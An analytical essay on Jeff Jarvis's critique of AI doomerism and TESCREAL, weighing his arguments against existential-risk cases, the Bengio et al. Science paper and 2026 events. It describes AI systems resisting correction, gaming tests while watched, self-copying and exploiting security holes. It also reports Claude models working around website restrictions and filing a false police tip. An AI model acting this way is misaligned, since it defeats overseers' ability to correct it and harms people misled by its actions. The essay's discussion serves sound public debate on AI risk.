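# Jeff Jarvis's critique of AI doomerism and TESCREAL

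## Jeff Jarvis and the claims he rejects

Jeff Jarvis is an American journalist and emeritus professor of journalism who rejects the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) may destroy humanity. He calls people who make that claim doomers, including the heads of AI companies who make it about their own products. He argues that the fear grew out of a cluster of Silicon Valley ideologies known by the acronym TESCREAL, and that it draws attention away from harm AI does now, such as biased output and fraud. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, Jarvis (2026) says that the doomers warn that their own technology could doom humankind and then conclude that they should have unfettered control over it.

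"I think AI's amazing," Jarvis wrote, even in a post attacking Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had predicted that AI would dwarf what people did with steam engines and electricity. Jarvis objected to the boast and to the idea that the makers of a technology decide what it will be for. Unlike some critics of AI doom, who think AI is feeble, he compares it to the printing press, as a powerful and unpredictable technology that societies learn to live with.

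### His career

Jarvis, born in 1954, started out in 1972 as the only journalist on a local weekly in Illinois, and the *Chicago Tribune* hired him two years later, while he was still a student. According to Stony Brook University's short biography, *Jeff Jarvis*, he was a columnist and editor at the *Tribune* and the *San Francisco Examiner*, a television critic for *People* and *TV Guide*, the creator and founding managing editor of *Entertainment Weekly*, and Sunday editor and associate publisher of the New York *Daily News*. He then ran Advance.net, the online arm of the publisher Advance, until 2005. He won a national audience by complaining about Dell's customer service on his blog, BuzzMachine, where he still publishes most of his attacks on AI doomers.

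Jarvis moved into teaching in 2005. He recalls being the first professor hired by the new journalism school of the City University of New York (CUNY), and he announced his retirement from it eighteen years later. ISOJ's *Jeff Jarvis*, a 2024 speaker's biography from a symposium on online journalism, calls him "soon to be emeritus". His author's note in the Columbia Journalism Review lists two later posts, both of which he held in 2026: visiting professor at Stony Brook University's School of Communication and Journalism and distinguished fellow at Montclair State University's Center for Cooperative Media.

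His books moved from business advice to history. *What Would Google Do?* (2009) urged companies to study and perhaps copy Google. *Public Parts* (2011) defended the openness of life online and argued against regulation to protect privacy, and the technology critic Evgeny Morozov harshly criticised it in *The New Republic*. *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023) looked for lessons in the age of print, and *Hot Type* (2026) tells the story of the Linotype, the machine that mechanised typesetting. His two decades of defending new media against alarm are poor evidence about AI in either direction, though a hostile reader could put his calm about AI down to habit.

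He also talks about AI every week on two podcasts. TWiT's *Intelligent Machines* began in August 2009 as *This Week in Google*, with Jarvis among its first hosts, and took its present name at the end of January 2025, when AI had become its main subject. His co-hosts are Leo Laporte, who founded the TWiT podcast network, and the journalist Paris Martineau. The show's 899th episode came out on December 2, 2026. On *AI Inside*, Jarvis and the technology journalist Jason Howell discuss the week's AI news and interview people who build the systems. Their guests have included product leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Jarvis's Google profile listed both podcasts in July 2026, along with a third, *Breaking the News*.

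Jarvis's newest role is editing "Intelligence: AI and Humanity", a series of non-technical books about what AI means for society. Bloomsbury Academic has launched the series and plans three to five titles a year. In one of the first three, Rumman Chowdhury, who works on the ethics of algorithms, will ask what intelligence is. Charlton McIlwain, a scholar of media and race, will examine whether Black Americans can use AI to overcome years of technological oppression, and Matthew Kirschenbaum, a professor of English and of AI, will write about a coming "Textpocalypse" that changes how people relate to text. Jarvis intends the series as a place for the humanities and social sciences because he thinks technologists have largely left them out of the discussion.

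### The case for existential risk

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. When Jarvis retells the argument for it, he is usually mocking it. The argument's defenders would put it roughly like this.

AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and no known law would stop progress at the human level. In some areas, machines already work at a scale that human teams struggle to match. Howell and Jarvis discussed an example on their show in May 2026. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in important software with the help of a model called Claude Mythos Preview. A system that outdid people at all of programming, research, planning and persuasion would have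 most of the skills people now use to get their way.

Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers in a network until its behaviour scores well on the training tasks, rather than by writing its goals into it line by line. Many different goals can lead to the same good scores, just as two students may hand in identical exams, one because she loves the subject and the other because she wants the grade, and nobody can tell them apart until the exams are over. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, and no known method does this reliably. Greater intelligence would not solve the problem by itself, because a more intelligent system might understand that its makers had wanted something else and still pursue its own goal.

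If an ordinary machine goes wrong, people can switch it off or rebuild it. But a system that pursues almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone shuts it down or replaces the goal, and more of it if it has money, computing power and freedom to act. A system that plans well therefore has a reason to avoid correction and gather resources, even without malice, consciousness or a survival instinct. It also has a reason to behave well in tests while people can still stop it, so good test results are limited evidence of how it will behave later.

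Suppose the system also plans better than the people who oversee it. Their attempts to correct it would fail, and they would lose control of it. Humanity might die out as a side effect of a project that needed the land and energy, or people might survive but no longer decide anything important. Neither outcome would allow a second try, unlike the boiler explosions and plane crashes that engineers learned from.

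Defenders of the argument do not have to be certain of it, because the loss would be permanent. Someone might give only even odds to each of four steps: that AI will surpass people, that its goals will then be wrong, that it will then resist correction, and that it will then win. Multiplied together, those odds give a risk of about 6 percent, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing. A sceptic can challenge the argument by showing that any one of the four steps is unlikely enough to make the overall risk small.

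Critics often tie the doomer argument to the Singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and set off an "intelligence explosion". An essay from the Social Science Research Council describes the doomer scenario this way and treats the warnings as an expression of ancient anxieties about the apocalypse. Some defenders do expect an explosion, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it. Slow progress leads to the same outcome if people keep handing decisions to systems whose goals they have failed to check.

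Jarvis rejects the first step of the argument, the idea of AGI. He calls it "BS for short" and sides with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now runs the company AMI Labs. LeCun and three co-authors argue that human intelligence is not general either, since each person is good at some things and incompetent at others, and that developers would do better to build specialised systems. This is a fair objection to AGI as a concept, but a weaker one to the argument about risk, which requires only a system that beats people at the tasks that bring power, even if it is bad at others. Jarvis also likes LeCun's view that people could still unplug intelligent machines. This directly conflicts with the argument about correction, which is that a capable system would have reason to stop people from unplugging it.

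Three statements of the case have become standard references. The oldest is the paperclip example of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, who described it in a 2003 paper and made it famous in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclips and the factories that make them. The machine isn't hostile to people, but its goal gives them no weight, and they are made of usable matter and might try to switch it off. Bostrom picked a silly goal on purpose, to show that a harmless-sounding one can end in catastrophe when a sufficiently capable machine pursues it. Jarvis retells the example as "Clippy's revenge", after Microsoft's old cartoon assistant, but he leaves out the part that needs an answer, which is why nobody could stop the machine.

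In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no argument, so its force depends entirely on who signed it. Jarvis considers the company heads' signatures a reason for suspicion.

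Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, went furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They want an international agreement to halt the development of such systems, with governments ready to enforce it. Many people who worry about AI think the danger is far lower, and refuting Yudkowsky and Soares would not refute those lower estimates.

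### What TESCREAL stands for

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym for seven overlapping ideas that they see as one bundle. Torres writes as a defector. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, describes ten years as an active member of the movement, from 2009 to 2019, and cites a 2023 survey that ranked Torres sixth among the most prolific writers on existential risk. It is a critics' label, and few of the people it describes use it of themselves. The seven ideas are these:

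- **Transhumanism** is the view that people should use technology to improve their bodies and minds beyond the limits of biology.
- **Extropianism**, a strand of transhumanism from the late 1980s, looks to technology and individual freedom for endless growth in intelligence and lifespan.
- **Singularitarianism** is the belief that machines will surpass human intelligence and transform the world at great speed, and that people should work to make this go well.
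- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, holds that humans and their machine descendants should spread through space and remake it.
- **Rationalism** here means a community, largely online and in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members try to reason with fewer errors; it has little to do with the older school of philosophy.
- **Effective altruism** is the project of using evidence and calculation to find out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good.
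- **Longtermism** is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Ben Goertzel, who wrote a manifesto for modern cosmism, has been a guest on *AI Inside*, and so has Torres.

### Where Jarvis makes his case

- **2023:** *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, his history of the age of print, which supplies many of his comparisons.
- **January 2024:** written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on AI and journalism.
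- **May 2024:** "Demote the doomsters", a BuzzMachine post against a paper on extreme AI risks in the journal *Science*.
- **July 3, 2024:** "The TESCREAL FAQ", an episode of AI Inside with Torres as the guest.
- **2024:** *The Web We Weave*, a book that defends the internet against moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the evidence.
- **2026:** the BuzzMachine post on Altman and OpenAI's principles.
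- **November 9, 2026:** *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, on the vocabulary of the AI companies.

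## His argument from the history of technology

Jarvis makes one historical argument across two books and several posts. He argues that new media have always frightened people, and that the fear has mostly been out of proportion. He calls AI a general machine, like the printing press, meaning a tool that people can put to uses its maker cannot foresee. In his view, the harm comes from people who misuse it. Nobody can predict every misuse, so nobody can build foolproof guardrails, the restrictions that companies put into a system to stop harmful uses. Jarvis concludes that the public should pay less attention to predictions of extinction and more to the harm AI already does, and should bring in the humanities and social sciences because they study people.

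### Moral panics

Most of *The Web We Weave* is about the internet, and Jarvis treats AI as the latest technology to get the same hostile reception. Critics accuse the internet of sorting people into echo chambers, robbing them of their attention, making them stupid and getting Donald Trump elected. Jarvis replies that older generations worried similarly about novels, comic books, radio and television. In *Review: The Web We Weave*, Wendy Grossman recognises the pattern from her childhood, when her parents banned comic books but ignored the hours she spent watching television.

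He applied the same diagnosis to AI in "Demote the doomsters", his post against the *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) had warned there that unchecked AI development could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Jarvis called this a mix of moral panic and technological determinism, the belief that technology drives history whatever people do. In his glossary of November 2026, he still mocks the idea of machines too powerful for anyone to control.

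Past moral panics are a good reason to ask alarmed people for arguments, but they do not show that any particular warning is false. People call an alarm a moral panic once they think it exaggerated. Nobody uses the term for the early warnings about asbestos or leaded petrol, which were right, so a list of past panics leaves out the cases that would count against dismissing new ones.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Jarvis compares AI with media, where the worry was about what people would read, watch and believe. Bengio and his co-authors compare it with nuclear energy, pharmaceuticals and aviation, where a faulty product can kill people who used it correctly. AI has something in common with both groups. Deciding which comparison is better requires looking at what AI systems can do, which the history of media such as comic books doesn't show.

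### What nobody could foresee in 1480

In *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, Jarvis describes the five centuries of print as an era that is now ending. Talking about the book on a World Economic Forum podcast, he imagined the forum meeting in 1480 to discuss the disruption caused by print. The delegates' books would still have looked handwritten, with no page numbers, title pages or paragraph indentations, and the delegates would have had no idea what was coming. He said print came into its own only around 1600, with Montaigne's essays, Cervantes's novel, the newspaper and a market for Shakespeare's plays (World Economic Forum, 2024).

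Jarvis applies the history of printing to AI in "Technology Does Not Belong to the Technologists" (2026), a post criticizing Sam Altman. He argues that Gutenberg did not foresee the Reformation and could not have controlled it. Once a tool is familiar and widely used, its inventors matter less than what everyone else makes with it. Jarvis calls Altman's confidence that he knows what AI will bring "the hubris of the present tense".

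This is a good argument against Altman, but it works just as well against Jarvis when he dismisses the danger. The delegates of 1480 could not have predicted the novel or the religious wars that followed the Reformation. If nobody can foresee what a general machine will do to a society, nobody can know that AI will turn out as well as print did. The argument counts against people who are nearly certain of doom, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, but it is no reason for someone who puts the danger at 5 percent to lower the figure to zero. That person may well have arrived at 5 percent because the future is so hard to foresee.

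In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar but more careful case. They also reject technological determinism and see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They say this will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. But their view is partly a prediction about the foreseeable future, which readers can check against events. Jarvis's analogy with Gutenberg is weaker in this respect because it is much harder to refute.

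In the roughly 150 years between Gutenberg's first Bibles and *Don Quixote*, printers, readers and rulers worked out what print was for and how to live with it. Jarvis thinks AI will spread differently. Announcing his book series, he wrote that print took capital to control and electronics took expertise to operate, whereas anyone with a phone and a human language can use AI, so people may adopt it broadly and fast. If he is right, societies will have far less time to adapt than they had with print, his main example.

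### Who does the harm

In *The Web We Weave*, Jarvis writes of the racism, division and ignorance that people blame on the internet, "The technology did not cause them—we did." He groups AI with the printing press, steam, the transmitter and the automobile as tools that people may use well or badly. According to an unsigned review of the book in *Kirkus Reviews*, his case rests on treating the internet, social media and AI as "mere tools" whose problems are solely the responsibility of the people who develop, manage and use them.

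In *The Internet's Sins Are Our Sins. But It Shouldn't Escape All Blame* (Christianity Today, 2024), Bonnie Kristian objects that tools also shape the people who use them. Someone who swings a hammer all day gets calloused hands and a bent back, and starts to see nails everywhere. Grossman makes a more technical complaint, that Jarvis says little about how design decisions change behaviour. Mastodon, a social network, left out the option to quote another user's post with a comment because its developers believed it encouraged abuse and pile-ons. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig remarked in 1999 that nobody could start a revolution in an AOL chatroom, because each held at most 23 people.

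These objections matter even more for AI than for the web. In "Demote the doomsters", Jarvis complains of ChatGPT's "saccharine voice", which he takes as an example of a machine passing as human. But OpenAI chose that voice, and it affects everyone who hears it, even if no user misuses the product. Kristian notices a related tension in the book, where Jarvis blames the makers of generative AI for its problems and not its users, although elsewhere he insists that users share the responsibility. He can perhaps hold both views, since both place the blame on people.

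Harm that no human intended is harder to fit into his argument. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on what its Claude models had done on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (*Fortune*, October 2026) describes a July incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website.

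People at Anthropic gave the model access to the live internet and are responsible for what followed, as Jarvis could point out. But his argument was about causes as well as blame, and "misuse" is the wrong word when nobody was trying to do anything wrong. The comparison with the printing press is also weak here, because a press has never produced a pamphlet that neither the author nor the printer had in mind.

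The incidents are still far from a loss of control. Anthropic called their impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in response. Nothing in the episode suggests that Claude could have prevented the suspension. Anyone who cites the episode as evidence for doom still has to explain how a future system would prevent one.

### The warning in *Science*

The paper that annoyed Jarvis has 25 authors and is more cautious and more practical than his post suggests. Bengio and his colleagues started from the race among companies to build systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work. They wrote that investment in training the leading models was tripling every year. They asked readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical domains within this decade or the next, though they did not claim to know what would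 happen.

They describe two ways in which people could lose control. In one, a system with the wrong goal pursues it by winning people's trust, acquiring money, copying itself across servers or exploiting security holes. In the other, people hand over control without any scheming by AI. Companies and armies that pay people to check every AI decision lose out to rivals that don't, so they give AI one important job after another.

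About half the paper is devoted to remedies. It recommends that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By its estimate, 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. It also calls on governments to protect whistleblowers and give outside auditors deep access to models from the start of development. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system stays within acceptable limits. Strict rules would take effect automatically if AI reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed.

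Jarvis's main complaint is that the paper by Bengio and colleagues "glosses over" the harm AI does now. His list of harms comes from the "Stochastic Parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors: bias, machines that pose as human, fraud, the treatment of the workers who clean training data, and damage to the environment. He is partly right. Bengio and colleagues give present harms only a few sentences, and they write nothing about data workers or the environmental effects of running AI. But they do say that misinformation and algorithmic discrimination are already evident, and they insist that dealing with present and future harms is "not a question of either/or".

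Jarvis is less convincing when he says that the authors look at the technology and forget the people who use it. They write about criminals, terrorists, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few hands, and they treat it as inevitable that someone will misuse AI. Their scenario of competing companies that gradually give up control is entirely about human institutions, a subject to which Jarvis's historians and sociologists might be able to contribute.

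Jarvis also objects to the idea that an AI could win trust and influence decision-makers. He sees in it two old mistakes from the study of media. The "hypodermic" theory holds that a message works on a passive audience like an injection, and the third-person effect is people's tendency to think that propaganda sways everyone but themselves. Media scholars have good reason to distrust both, and their doubts are a useful check on claims that a machine could talk anyone into anything. Yet Jarvis counts fraud by machines that sound human among the real dangers of the present. Such fraud succeeds only if a machine can gain someone's trust, and it may need to deceive only one person who has the right password.

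The text contradicts his remaining charge, that the authors expect technology to solve the problems of technology. They say they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, which is why they ask for extreme governance measures if it fails. They want AI companies held liable for harm that the companies could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, not, as he suggests, for everything anyone does with a model.

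Jarvis calls for hearing from other disciplines. At least five of the 25 authors came from outside computer science, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose name Jarvis marks with a question mark, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Still, most of the authors are computer scientists, and his request for more historians is reasonable whether or not the warning is correct.

### Too many fools

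Jarvis's argument about guardrails has aged better than the rest of the post. He argues that if people can ask a machine to do anything, they will make requests its makers never imagined, and that the makers cannot make it foolproof because "there are too many fools among us". Gutenberg could not design movable type to prevent people from using it to print propaganda or incite witch hunts.

The comparison is a little unfair to AI companies, because they can train a model to refuse requests, and Gutenberg could not do the same with a press. The model will sometimes refuse the wrong person, and a clever user will sometimes get around it, but an imperfect guardrail still stops most people who try. How much it is worth depends on the harm. If thousands of petty swindlers each try once, a guardrail that stops nine attempts out of ten prevents nine-tenths of the fraud, which is well worth having.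 But a determined attacker who tries ten times, with the same odds each time, has about a 65 percent chance of getting through at least once, and one success may be enough if he wants help with a biological weapon.

Bengio and his colleagues agree with Jarvis that guardrails are imperfect. They say tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, so they ask for large safety margins and for defences outside the model. Jarvis concludes instead that the search for failsafe guardrails is futile and that attention should move to users. His conclusion is sensible if the harm users can do is limited, as it was with print. If it isn't, the lack of failsafe guardrails is a reason to fear AI more, and doomers could use this part of his argument almost unchanged.

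### Is generality the wrong goal?

In "Rethinking intelligence" (2026), Jarvis turns from the uses of AI to the ambition behind it. He adopts the case against AGI that LeCun and three co-authors had made that February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people think their intelligence is general only because they cannot see what they are bad at. Evolution fitted people for a narrow set of tasks that mattered to survival. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is good only compared with other humans, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better.

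Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this line of thought confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and his co-authors answer that no brain has enough of any of these, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

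For AI they draw on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method works best for every problem. They argue that a system with limited energy will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks than if it takes on an infinite number, so an AI that predicts protein structures should not also do the laundry. The theorem is sound, but it covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern that anyone could learn or would want to. The tasks people care about are far fewer and have much in common. They also grant that a system can gain from learning several tasks together when those tasks share an underlying structure.

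Mathematical results in 2026 challenged the idea that a machine has to specialise to excel. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Claude also writes software and fills in web forms. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a single unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Three of the manuscripts contained a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

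So the model made progress on fewer than one problem in ten, and a defender of specialisation can fairly say that a system built only for mathematics might have done better. Goldfeder and his colleagues also note that some apparently general models send each query to a specialised part of the network. But if that counts as specialisation, a specialised system can do a very wide range of work, and calling a system specialised is no longer very reassuring.

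The paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. Such an AI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also take on useful tasks that humans cannot. Jarvis praises the paper as an answer to men who dream of surpassing human intelligence in every way, but he seems not to have noticed how close its goal is to theirs.

Jarvis adds a point about safety that the paper does not make. He says LeCun believes that the makers of a specialised system can limit what it does, and therefore its power. This is sensible, since a program that only folds proteins does not need access to a bank account. LeCun himself is not worried about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. But his proposal is about what companies should build, and the leading ones are building general-purpose systems.

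Even a narrow system can be dangerous. A program that could only break into computers could cause a disaster in the hands of a criminal or a hostile state. Escaping human control would probably take some mixture of hacking, planning and persuasion, so in practice it matters how good current models are at those.

On that question Jarvis has some support from METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In October 2026 it published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned goals. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

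This is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 were not about to take over, and Jarvis can fairly cite it, but it becomes less reassuring as models improve. METR judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that a higher risk would have been discovered.

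## His argument about ideology and the word "safety"

Three days after the US midterm elections of November 2026, *Politico* ran a headline announcing that "AI doomers" had won. Jarvis wrote his glossary that month in response. He accepted the story's description of the winners as safety hawks, populists and child-safety advocates, but he objected to the name. He uses "doomers" for the people who build AI, and he thought *Politico* had applied their label to their opponents.

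Jarvis writes that leading technologists and investors deliberately confuse the public by using ordinary words in private senses, and that credulous reporters pass the confusion on. He contrasts what "we" mean by "future", "human", "altruism", "doom", "safety" and other words with what "the AI cultists" mean by them. He traces the private meanings to the TESCREAL ideologies.

### Who won the midterms?

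Democrats took control of Congress, and anger about data centres helped them in several important races, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. The best guide to the *Politico* quarrel is *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), which sorts the big political spenders into three camps.

One camp, funded by the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light regulation. It lost every competitive general-election race it entered. A second camp, the "AI populists", drew on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. All ten candidates it opposed lost. The populists think the trouble with AI is who controls it, which is close to Jarvis's view. He is right that "doomers" is the wrong word for them, and it is also wrong for most people who simply want AI to slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think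 AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists five national polls in which 55 to 77 percent of adults took that view.

But the remaining camp, the Public First network, undermines Jarvis's correction. It wants binding rules for the leading companies because it thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to the network's political committees. The network's Democrats won, though most of its Republicans lost. Amodei is a doomer by Jarvis's definition, so some doomers did win. They were asking for rules that would bind their own company, which is hard to reconcile with seeking "unfettered control".

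None of this shows that AI decided the election. Gage points out that most of the populists' targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters named corruption or the cost of living.

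### From counting happiness to claiming wealth

Jarvis begins his account of the ideology with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total happiness. He says the AI leaders believe they can calculate that total. Once they count everyone who might live in the far future, today's injustices, plagues and wars look small beside anything that might stop those people from existing. Effective altruists began by buying mosquito nets, but this reasoning implies that they should invest in superintelligent AI instead. And since they believe they know best how to invest society's wealth, they conclude that they should have more of it, which Jarvis calls their "wealth gospel".

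The early steps describe a real line of thought, but the later ones are much less secure. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply to the TESCREAL critique in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan reports that large effective altruist funders spread their money between charities for people alive now and charities for the future. Brennan also describes people who work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to malaria nets. To support the claim that altruists believe they deserve to be rich, Jarvis offers the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange. Brennan says effective altruists condemned the fraud, and Jarvis quotes nobody who defends the principle that altruists deserve wealth.

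### Bostrom's number

Jarvis puts the number of future people at 10⁵⁴ and credits the figure to Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's figure, published in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), is in years of life. He estimated that a civilisation that spread through space and ran human minds on computers could have at least 10⁵⁴ years of human experience, or 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. Jarvis's number of people is therefore a hundred times too high, though the difference hardly matters at this scale. He also leaves out the paper's more modest estimate of 10¹⁶ hundred-year lives, which assumes that a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, with no space travel and no minds in computers.

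The large figure does strange things to a calculation. Suppose there is only a 1 percent chance that it is right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Suppose also that a donation lowers the probability of extinction by one part in 10²⁰, far too little for anyone to detect. The donation then saves

10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ expected lives.

Rescuing a billion people from certain death saves only 10⁹ lives, so someone who cares only about maximising expected lives would let the billion die and make the donation.

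Jarvis has good reason to be appalled by this, but longtermism alone does not imply it. The donor must also believe that creating a happy life is as good as saving one, that a minute chance of a vast gain is worth its full expected value, and that nobody's rights limit what she may do to get it. A longtermist can reject all three beliefs. According to Brennan, philosophers in the movement call such arguments "Pascal's mugging", generally treat them as a paradox, and often try to find the flaw.

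Brennan concedes, though, that few effective altruists can give a principled reason for where they "get off the crazy train", their phrase for no longer following an argument when its conclusions become monstrous. Only the donor's good sense protects the billion people in the example. A critic may reasonably want a firmer safeguard from people with so much money and influence.

Worry about AI does not depend on any of these numbers. If AI had a 6 percent chance of killing everyone, a policy that cut the chance to 5 percent would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. People can think that worthwhile without counting future generations. This supports Brennan's main contention that the critics and the longtermists are really arguing about facts, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it with or without longtermism.

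### The link to eugenics

Jarvis takes the ideological story largely from a 2024 *First Monday* paper by Gebru and Torres, subtitled "Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". They argue that the wish to build AGI descends from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Transhumanists hope to use technology to improve humanity, which the older eugenicists hoped to do by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres think the habit of ranking people by intelligence survived in transhumanism, along with much of the old prejudice.

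Transhumanism did grow out of eugenics, but that doesn't make the two alike. Eugenics did its worst harm when governments sterilised people by force, whereas most transhumanists want individuals to decide for themselves whether to be enhanced. The paper also contains a better argument, which doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test a system built for a stated purpose, but nobody can say what it would mean for an undefined, all-purpose system to pass. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks.

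Jarvis adds that Oxford ousted Bostrom and his Future of Humanity Institute when racist emails from his past came to light. Bostrom did write such an email to a mailing list in the 1990s, and he apologised for it when it surfaced in January 2023. But according to the institute's closing statement, its troubles began in 2020, when the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, the institute closed in April 2024, and Bostrom then resigned. The email may have lost him support at the end, but it cannot explain a freeze that began more than two years before it surfaced.

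Jarvis's other example is a 2010 guest post that Amodei wrote for the charity evaluator GiveWell about where to give $10,000. Jarvis found it in a *New York Times* profile. Amodei compared a tuberculosis charity that mainly helped adults with one that helped vaccinate children in African villages. He thought an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death", because adults are capable of deeper experiences. Jarvis calls this the bridge from utilitarianism and longtermism to eugenics.

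The quotation is accurate, and many people will dislike it. But both charities served people who were alive in 2010, so the far future was not at issue. Amodei was judging how bad a death is at different ages. Health economists did the same in early studies of the global burden of disease, which gave more weight to a year of young adulthood than to a year of infancy. Someone may think that judgement badly wrong, but it contains no plan to breed better humans.

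### One creed or several?

Throughout the glossary, Jarvis writes "they" as though Musk, Bostrom, Amodei, Bankman-Fried and Yudkowsky held one set of beliefs. Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label has a more limited use, which is to show outsiders the assumptions shared by people who otherwise disagree. Republicans and Democrats disagree about almost everything, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in voting, free speech and equal laws. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future. But it is a mistake to infer that anyone who holds one of the seven ideas holds the other six. Many effective altruists who fear AI, for example, have no interest in transhumanism.

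Yudkowsky is the hardest case for Jarvis. The glossary says he wants all AI stopped until people are ready, or else destroyed with thermonuclear weapons so that the survivors learn their lesson. In an essay for *Time* in March 2023, Yudkowsky actually proposed an international ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an airstrike. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce the ban, but he did not propose using nuclear weapons on AI.

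The real proposal is still alarming. Brennan defends it as the kind of calculation governments have made since 1945, because almost anything one nuclear power does to another affects the risk of war. This defence works only if AI is about as dangerous as Yudkowsky believes, which is a factual question.

His proposal also fits badly with the idea that doomers want control of AI, since a company that followed it would have nothing to sell. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a split among safety advocates. Some want to persuade developers to stop, while others want the developers they consider most responsible to stay in the lead. Jarvis's suspicion has no force against the first strategy, but it has some against the second, which turns a warning about AI into a reason for a particular company to build it.

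His allies also differ among themselves. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin", since both expect AI to become autonomous and powerful. The three writers consider the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or nonexistent. Jarvis is an enthusiast, so the title of Bender and Hanna's book, *The AI Con*, would not suit him well.

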